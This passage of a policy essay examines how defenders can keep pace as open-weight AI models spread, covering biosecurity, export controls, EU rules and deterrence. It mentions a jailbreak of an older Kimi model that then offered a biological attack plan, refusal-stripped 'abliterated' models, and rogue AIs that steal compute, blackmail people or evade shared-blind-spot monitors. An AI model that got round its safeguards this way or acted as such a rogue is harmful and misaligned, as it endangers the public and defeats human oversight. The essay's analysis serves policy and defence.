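| | Software | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| What finding a weakness gives the defender | Often most of what it needs to write a repair | A warning, but no vaccine or treatment |
| Cost of giving everyone the defence | Very low per copy | Factories, transport and staff for every dose or mask |
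| Time to develop and distribute it | Often days or weeks | Usually months or years |
| After a failure | Backups can restore many systems | Infected people can infect others, and deaths are permanent |

The differences matter most for saturation, the point at which a defender has covered every gap. A software company could in principle find nearly all the important flaws in one program, but nobody can develop a vaccine for every possible pathogen. Publishing a list of the most dangerous pathogens would also help attackers, whereas a software company can release a fix along with the warning.

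Defenders have one advantage in biology, because they don't have to protect everybody. If each infected person would infect $R$ others in an unprotected population, an outbreak shrinks once the protected share $c$ satisfies

$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

For $R = 3$ this means 67% of people, and for $R = 10$ it means 90%. But they have to be protected before the disease reaches them. Suppose each infected person infects three others every five days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. There would be 20 rounds of infection, and $3^{20}$ is about 3.5 billion, so without precautions the disease could reach most of humanity before the first dose. If masks and other measures halved $R$ to 1.5, each original case would lead to only about 3,300 infections in the twentieth round.

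Measures that work against many diseases are therefore especially valuable, because people can prepare them without knowing which pathogen will come. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and antivirals that work against many viruses. She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop some attackers before they have a pathogen. AI can help design a vaccine or analyse test results, but people still have to distribute masks. A buffer of six months might be long enough to stockpile masks, but rarely long enough to develop a universal flu vaccine.

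### Evidence of biological misuse

There is much less evidence of real harm in biology than in hacking. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned the accounts involved and reported them. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. If someone used a downloaded model this way, there might be no record of it.

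Nobody can monitor an attacker's conversation with a model running on local hardware, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, which can leave traces. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* therefore goes too far when it concludes that capable local models have made this kind of misuse impossible to detect. The traces are a reason to put more effort into screening suppliers' customers, especially as open models improve.

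A model's willingness to answer is also poor evidence of how much it helps. The security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of an older Kimi model, which then offered the user a plan for a biological attack. This shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the plan would have worked or that a beginner could have followed it.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested more directly whether AI gives novices practical help. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

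This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. But so few people in either group finished that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. It also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who would be more dangerous even without it.

The trial can't show what the models of late 2026 would do. At Anthropic's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown about sixteenfold in the 16 months after the trial's models. We can infer little from that estimate about laboratory skills, since much of the difficulty in lab work is handling samples and noticing small mistakes. But newer models may be better at spotting such mistakes from a photograph or a description, and only a new trial could show how much this helps.

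Toner thought in 2025 that the biological buffer had already begun for help with known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had judged its models close to giving novices meaningful assistance. The trial suggests that defenders had more time than that judgement implied, but they would be unwise to assume that the same is true of the next models.

### Laws that only defenders obey

An AI that breaks away from its owner might be harder to stop than a human attacker with a similar model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this case in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), where AGI means an AI with general human-level ability. He argues that even if some AIs are well behaved and helpful, they might not be able to protect the world from a badly behaved AI with similar abilities, because their owners want them to respect laws and other people's rights.

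The best way to find a rogue AI might be to search every large computer where it could hide, but most of those computers belong to people who haven't agreed to a search. A well-behaved AI would have to ask the owners for permission, while a rogue AI could steal computing power, blackmail people or threaten to release a pathogen. The rogue AI also has less to protect, since it may not care whether crops or cities survive.

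*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the same asymmetry and adds that a rogue AI may need to win in only one field. With five independent ways to gain control, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 41% chance overall. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* notes that if defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first. But it predicts that a hostile superintelligence would choose a weapon that people can't defend against, so good network security would not be enough on its own.

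*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several layers of defence, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If each of four layers independently stops 70% of attacks, fewer than 1% get through. But this requires layers that don't share the same weaknesses. Four AI monitors derived from the same base model might all miss the same attack, which is one reason to include human checks and physical limits.

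Obeying the law also has advantages, which Byrnes's argument can obscure. Law-abiding defenders can buy chips openly, share information and call the police, while a fugitive AI has to get its computing power without anyone noticing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, still depended on machines that other people could switch off. A cautious owner is a far greater danger to a rogue AI in that position than to one that has already built the hidden factories described in Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*.

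Governments could also change the law to set out in advance who may disconnect a data centre and what evidence they need. Governments often suspend ordinary rules during wars and epidemics. Agreeing on these powers early would save time in an emergency, but officials could use them against political opponents. Courts could review each shutdown afterwards and award owners compensation for mistakes. The hardest decisions would come before anyone could prove that an AI had gone rogue, when defenders would have to either act on suspicion or give it more time to hide.

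## Can the spread be slowed, and what would that cost?

Nobody can recall published weights, so no law passed now will undo the release of Kimi K3. Governments and developers can still affect whether the next model spreads, how soon, and who can run it at scale. They can act at four points, but each leaves some actors out of reach.

| Point | What can happen there | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
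|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers protect weights, resist distillation and test the model | Developers who are willing or legally obliged | Developers in countries with no such duty |
| At release | A developer or government withholds, delays or weakens the published version | Everyone who would have downloaded it | Anyone who can build an equivalent |
| At hosting | Platforms remove files, and cloud companies check customers and cut off abusers | Casual users and those who rent | Owners with a saved copy and their own machines |
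| At chips | Governments limit sales and rentals of accelerators | Large training runs and large numbers of agents | Small operators, and buyers of chips from other suppliers |

The developer's decision at release has the widest reach because it applies to every possible owner. Controls by hosts are the least effective way to stop a determined owner, but they are still useful. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says the firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. That makes sense for rented models, because a host can see unusual traffic, but less so for files that people download. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models modified to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face could delete them all, but anyone with a few hundred dollars could make new ones.

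### China's draft export controls

China's government has more influence over open releases than any other, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models. Chinese models had 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to Hugging Face figures cited in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop open-weight releases at any time, so it evidently didn't regard Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models help Chinese companies attract users, investors and staff, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change the government's mind, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the government already watches the domestic internet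 closely.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an exporter would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least $10^{26}$ operations to train it
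- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and would meet the second condition if it were new. It probably wouldn't meet the first. At six operations per active weight per token, a model built like K3 reaches the limit only after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times (104 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{14}$$

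tokens. That is 160 trillion, several times what developers typically use. The ranking condition could catch smaller models that perform unusually well. It also moves with the frontier, so a developer may not know when it starts training whether it will need a licence at the end.

The draft would require a licence to install a restricted model on foreign infrastructure, but not to use one through an app, a website or an API (the interface through which customers' software reaches a hosted model), or to run a lightweight version on a user's device. This distinction is roughly the same as the one between open and closed models, and it exempts access that a developer can later cut off.

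It is less clear that the draft would slow open releases. Anything already public is exempt, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry promise that open-source technology will receive automatic licences and can be exported once registered. Registration has been compulsory since 16 October. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). An Australian analyst quoted by Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* thought it was still unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice, and that compliance work could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies.

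The consultation ended on 15 November, and no final rules seem to have followed yet. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note of 1 December, says the final scope is still to come, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the measures a proposal on 3 December. As the Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) puts it, Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow, "but is making clear that it can." For now the main effect is that the ministry learns about exports in advance and has a procedure it could tighten.

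### What Chinese developers changed

Some developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the full version's weights when it released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before publishing it, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The draft gives developers a reason to weaken these skills. Restricted technologies get automatic licences, but the draft would ban the export of AI-driven tools that generate malicious code if they meet certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A company that wants to keep publishing its models has to keep them out of that category. The companies may have had other motives. Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm, and Alibaba can earn more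 from a flagship model that customers have to rent.

Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its new flagship could matter most. Qwen has more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, by the Manhattan Institute's count, and their owners can keep using the weights they have but can't move to the new model. Weakening a skill is less dependable than withholding the model. The founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that stripping offensive material from training was a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect". An owner with good data might restore much of what Tencent removed.

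### American controls on models

American export law generally doesn't cover software and technical information that anyone can obtain freely. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of certain closed models but likewise excluded published ones. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce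 promotion centre, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). A government can thus stop the use of a closed model within hours, but no directive to Moonshot AI could stop the use of K3.

The administration was divided over Chinese open models during the summer. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks championed open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Some officials suggested that restrictions on Chinese open models were coming. Tech Policy Press called banning them a terrible idea but argued that open models should still go through the government's risk review.

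It seems unsettled whether the review will cover open-weight models. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has examined several Chinese open models, but if it finds a danger after a model is published, it can only warn people. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress hasn't passed it. Its high computing threshold is also better suited to American laboratories' models than to models like K3, which can come close to the frontier with much less training computation.

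### What the new chip rule can reach

The United States has much more influence over chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, or group of linked data centres, that will give companies based in China, Russia and some 20 other places access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 Nvidia H100s.

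The number is low enough to stop some projects and high enough to allow others. If each H100 manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, 750 of them manage $3 \times 10^{17}$. For a model with K3's 104 billion active weights, that gives:

| Task | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| Retrain on 1 trillion tokens | 24 days |
| Pre-train on 30 trillion tokens | About 2 years |
| Use $10^{26}$ operations, China's proposed threshold | More than 10 years |

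The same chips could run 23 copies of K3. So the rule does little to stop a Chinese company from running or adapting an existing model abroad, but it makes pre-training a competitive new one there very slow. A company could rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected sites, though splitting one training run across them would be difficult.

The early reports are consistent with this. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot AI's operations says the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company loses all overseas computing power. The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to at least six. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late, but it was due in November and the rule took effect only on the 19th of that month, so the rule can hardly be the whole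 reason.

Existing overseas suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case. The longer-term effect depends on whether Huawei's chips can sustain large training runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says 2027 will be critical for finding out whether they can.

Chip controls may also encourage Chinese start-ups to publish their weights. Webster lists the chip shortage among their reasons for doing so, since they struggle to serve customers and train the next model at the same time. A tighter shortage could therefore weaken their models but give the start-ups more reason to publish them.

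### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

European law instead addresses who is responsible for a derivative model. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, among other duties. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate its safety, reduce its risks and report incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt it.

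Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is indicative. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

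For a model like K3, that fallback limit is 5.3 trillion tokens of retraining, or about $9 million of rented H100 time. The hospital firm will stay far below it when it trains on a few thousand notes, and so will the criminal group when it removes the refusals. OpenAI's experiments show that a modification far below the limit can make a model much more willing to help with dangerous requests.

The rule is a sensible way to spare small businesses paperwork, but it uses computing power to measure how much a model has changed, which is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Regulators could add a second test based on whether the modifier removed safeguards or added a dangerous skill. This test would be harder to apply and wouldn't deter criminals, but it could cover companies that openly publish or sell such versions.

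### The letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, while Washington was debating restrictions, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. By 3 August, the list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270, which supersedes the press count of about 70. It includes Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

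The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and customers to depend less on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they reject a ban. They argue that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that a few closed providers would be "single points of failure". They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". On distillation, they want targeted action against unlawful copying but no limits on the technique itself.

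Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned systems. He thinks open weights may make these more likely, but that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not stop the attackers.

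He proposes three measures instead: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to some of them because biological weapons threaten it too.

The two sides agree on more than their public argument suggested. Both oppose a ban and want action against unlawful copying. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The signatories want restrictions only in response to demonstrated harm, whereas Amodei wants models tested before release to decide whether they are too risky to publish. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, testing first is safer, because by the time the harm was demonstrated it would be too late to prevent it. But mandatory tests can amount to a ban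 if they are slow, expensive or impossible for an open model to pass, and Amodei doesn't explain in his letter how to avoid that.

### Between a ban and immediate release

A developer can also publish in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, each larger than the last, between February and November, and watched for misuse in between. A developer today might give access first to selected defenders, then to paying customers, and finally release the weights. Each stage gives people time to prepare. But the developer can learn little from customers' behaviour at the second stage about what someone will do once they can retrain the model, so it also needs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

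Another option is to decide model by model and set conditions according to risk, as an article in Just Security recommends. According to the article, export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access in practice. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation across society. This fits the evidence that no safeguard withstands a well-funded owner for long.

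Holding back a model's weights slows the spread only until another developer publishes an equivalent. If an American model is five months ahead of the best open model, holding back its weights will probably gain at most about five months. If the model is no better than what is already available, holding it back gains nothing. The largest gains come from delaying the few models that would clearly advance what anyone can download, and from getting Chinese and American developers to delay at the same level of risk.

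The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes a trade that would lead to more open releases. American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the proposal would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Its main aim is to give developers an alternative to Chinese models.

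The released models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratories' newest work. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. If Chinese open models are six months behind the frontier, an American model published when it is twelve months old would attract few users. Publishing it at three months would give defenders less time to prepare. With a fixed release date, hospitals and software companies would at least know when to expect the next jump in capability. Congress would also have to limit the safe harbour to security, since rivals who may legally discuss threats could be tempted to discuss prices and release dates too.

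### Treating AI like nuclear material

The most drastic plan comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes treating the ingredients of powerful AI somewhat like fissile material. States would track every high-end AI chip, stop smuggling, and guard the weights of the most dangerous models like weapons secrets. Chips might report their location and stop working if they turned up in the wrong place.

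The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for weights. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors can count them. Nobody can count the copies of a file, and a state that hands over a copy of its weights still has the original, which isn't true of uranium.

The second part of the plan deals with the great powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state that sees a rival close to overwhelming AI to sabotage the project. It might start with spying and hidden interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither should dare to try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe something like it already exists.

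Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM it has to act beforehand, on an estimate of what a rival's research will lead to. Let $q$ be the chance that the project would bring the rival dominance, $s$ the chance that sabotage prevents this, and $e$ the chance that sabotage starts a war. If the state considers dominance and war equally bad, sabotage makes sense only when

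$$q\,s > e.$$

With $s = 50\%$ and $e = 10\%$, the state should act only if it thinks $q$ is above 20%. While a project still looks speculative, $q$ is probably lower than that, so the threat of sabotage is hard to believe. Later $q$ is higher, but $s$ may have fallen because the rival has hidden backups of its weights or spread its work over many sites. The plan needs a period when the danger is already obvious and sabotage still works, and there may not be one.

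In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can find a large data centre but may miss a better algorithm or mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough. A state could then strike a rival too late or for no reason. Better inspection would help, but it would also show saboteurs what to target.

Even defenders of MAIM can't use it against the spread of published models. A state could plausibly target a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, but not the 32 accelerators that run one copy of K3, which could be in any of tens of thousands of buildings. Threats of sabotage could at best stop one state from gaining a decisive lead, so measures against criminals and terrorists would have to come from the other part of the plan.

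### What restrictions cost

Restricting open models would weaken price competition. Any company with servers can host an open model, and the Manhattan Institute points out that competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A closed developer faces less pressure to lower its prices. Outside researchers would also lose one of the few promising ways to find a planted loyalty, because they need the weights to examine a model's internal activity. Defenders would lose a backup that Hugging Face badly needed in July.

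Slowing the spread would also make users more dependent on a few suppliers, a risk Anthropic's customers discovered in June. A hospital firm that had built its waiting-list system on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. If the firm had run an open model on its own machines, nobody else could have switched it off.

Open models also create dependence, but more slowly. If Beijing stopped new releases, a firm using a Chinese model could keep its copy but would fall further behind. The firm also has to trust whoever trained the model. The Manhattan Institute cites a CrowdStrike finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. There is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, and such flaws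 could be an accidental result of training. One strong argument against purely American restrictions, made in a Just Security article, is that governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford closed systems would turn to Chinese models.

Restrictions also concentrate power. If only three companies and two governments may hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on their restraint, and any of them could use the same restrictions to protect a lead.

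These drawbacks are a strong argument against a general ban, but they are much smaller for a rule covering only the few models each year that raise the level of danger. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and such a rule would leave almost all of them alone. A university that has to wait six months for the newest model can work with its predecessor. The rule would still have to specify who decides which models it covers, how quickly they must decide, and how a developer can appeal. Without such limits, a government could keep extending the rule to more models.

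### What is worth doing either way

Several measures are useful even if every attempt to slow the spread fails. Patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stocking protective equipment work against attackers whatever model they use, and against some who use none. Testing models before release also helps. If a test finds that a model can break into hospital networks and its developer releases it anyway, hospitals that learn this a month ahead can at least disconnect their most vulnerable machines.

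Tools for inspecting weights also become more useful as models spread, because more owners will be running systems that someone else trained. Hosts will also have more reason to agree on what to do when an agent escapes or a customer starts an attack. Such agreements would cover many smaller owners, who will keep renting from hosts because it is cheaper.

Chip controls are more of a gamble. They can delay the next generation of open models by months, possibly longer, but they become less effective as Chinese chips improve, and they encourage China to depend less on American suppliers. They help most if governments use the delay for the repairs and tests, because slower progress in open models does little to protect a hospital that still hasn't installed last year's software updates.
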